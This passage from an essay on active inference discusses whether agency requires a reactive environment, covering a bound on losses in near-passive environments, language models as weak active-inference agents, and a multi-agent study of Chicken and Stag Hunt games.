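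However, a symmetrical statistical relation doesn't imply that each side affects the other. A report from the office worker's roof sensor carries about 0.12 bits of information about the weather, and the weather carries the same amount about the report. Yet tampering with the sensor changes the report without changing the weather. The blanket condition holds for the woman who bets on the weather, even though her bets don't affect it.

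The physical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A commuter who opens an umbrella moves some air, and this might eventually affect where it rains. But he can't predict whether it will make rain more or less likely on any given day, so given what he knows, the probability of rain is practically the same whether he opens the umbrella or not.

One can also calculate how little a very small influence matters. Suppose that an agent sees the present state and earns between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that its choice of action never changes the probability of any set of next states by more than ε. With n − t steps left, a choice can change the expected value of those steps by at most ε(n − t). An agent that always does what is best for the moment therefore loses at most

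ε × n(n − 1) / 2

over n steps, compared with the best possible plan. If ε is one in a billion and the agent acts once a day for ten years, the total loss is below 0.007, or less than 1% of what it could earn in a single day. An environment can thus be passive for practical purposes even if no environment is perfectly passive.

The symmetry argument changes the meaning of "respond" more than it answers the original question. If every lock and maze counts as a reactive actor, the reactivity thesis can no longer explain why poker differs from opening a lock. Leventov's essay partly restores the distinction by treating agency as a matter of degree. Following Levin, it holds that experiments should determine which description of a system gives the best prediction and control. For a lock, that description will presumably be mechanical.

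Language models are a useful test of the symmetry argument because their initial training is close to passive. While a model trains on existing text, its predictions cannot change the next word. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit discusses a 2023 paper that describes language models as unusual active-inference agents. They predict what they will observe, as the theory requires, but their actions only weakly affect what they observe.

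The loop is stronger over longer periods. What one model writes can end up in a later model's training data, and Leventov treats a whole series of models as an agent for related reasons. He also points out that a chatbot can tell earlier replies from later ones within a conversation but not across conversations. The loop is tighter still when a language model works as a software agent, since it can run a program, read the error message and revise the program.

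Kulveit's account fits poorly with the view that predictive models exist because of actors that react to the agent. A language model learns to predict during the stage of training when its outputs have the least effect on its later inputs. Much of its training text describes people reacting to one another, so reactive actors may still shape what it learns, but those people are not reacting to the model.

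### Interacting with agents that have other goals

The T-maze and the seasonal grid contain no opponents. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that active inference lacks an account of strategic interaction between goals. If he is right, the theory explains why an agent might need a model when it is alone, but is less clear about strategic interaction, where the reactivity thesis is most plausible. Leventov's essay also concedes that game theory may predict agents' behaviour better than active inference does when they are playing a game.

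Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, agree that the theory has lacked a clear framework for such cases and propose one. Each agent in their model keeps a separate belief about how likely each opponent is to cooperate, and learns how these probabilities change after its own actions. It knows its own payoffs but not its opponents'. It turns its payoffs into preferences, predicts the outcomes of cooperating and defecting, and tends to choose the action with the lower expected free energy.

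The researchers first had agents play Chicken, in which the worst outcome is for everyone to defect. After 500 rounds they changed the game to a Stag Hunt, in which players do best if they hunt a stag together. In the two-player version, a successful hunt earns each player 4 and a failed one earns the lone hunter 1. A player who stays out earns 3 if the other hunts and 2 if neither does. If she thinks the other will hunt with probability c, hunting is better when

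4c + (1 − c) > 3c + 2(1 − c),

which means that c must be above one half. This leaves out the bonus for information, but it shows why an agent's beliefs about its opponent matter.

Two agents playing Chicken usually settled into a pattern where one defected and the other cooperated. In the trial the researchers describe in detail, the agents swapped roles when the game changed, because each now matched the move it had learned to expect from the other. After a period in which neither could predict the other well, both came to cooperate most of the time.

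The researchers ran 50 trials of each of two three-player versions of the stag hunt. When two hunters were enough to catch the stag, all three agents ended up hunting it in every trial, but when the hunt required all three, none of them did.

The payoffs explain this result. At the end of Chicken, one agent was defecting and the other two were cooperating. Each cooperator therefore expected one of its opponents to join the hunt. If the hunt required two agents, the cooperator would earn 4 by hunting and 2 by staying out. If it required three, the cooperator would earn only 1 by hunting, so it stayed out. The defector then had no reason to hunt either.

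Reducing the reward for staying out while the others hunted produced cooperation in only a minority of trials. Having the agents first play the version that required two hunters worked better. By the time the hunt required all three, they had learned to expect cooperation from one another.

The model from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues partly answers Ngo's challenge. Its agents form beliefs about their opponents and adapt to them, and past behaviour affects which outcome they reach. But they represent an opponent only by its tendency to cooperate, not by its goals or its beliefs about them. They also compare single actions instead of planning several moves ahead. In this respect they resemble players in fictitious play, an older method in which each player estimates its opponents' strategies from past moves and chooses the best response. The researchers suggest that agents could also consider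 more complex types of opponent, such as one that copies the other player's last move.

Their results also show that agents that each minimise their own expected free energy don't necessarily minimise the group's total. In three-player Chicken, two agents cooperated while the third defected, and the total rose. The group's total therefore can't replace an account of how the agents' goals conflict.
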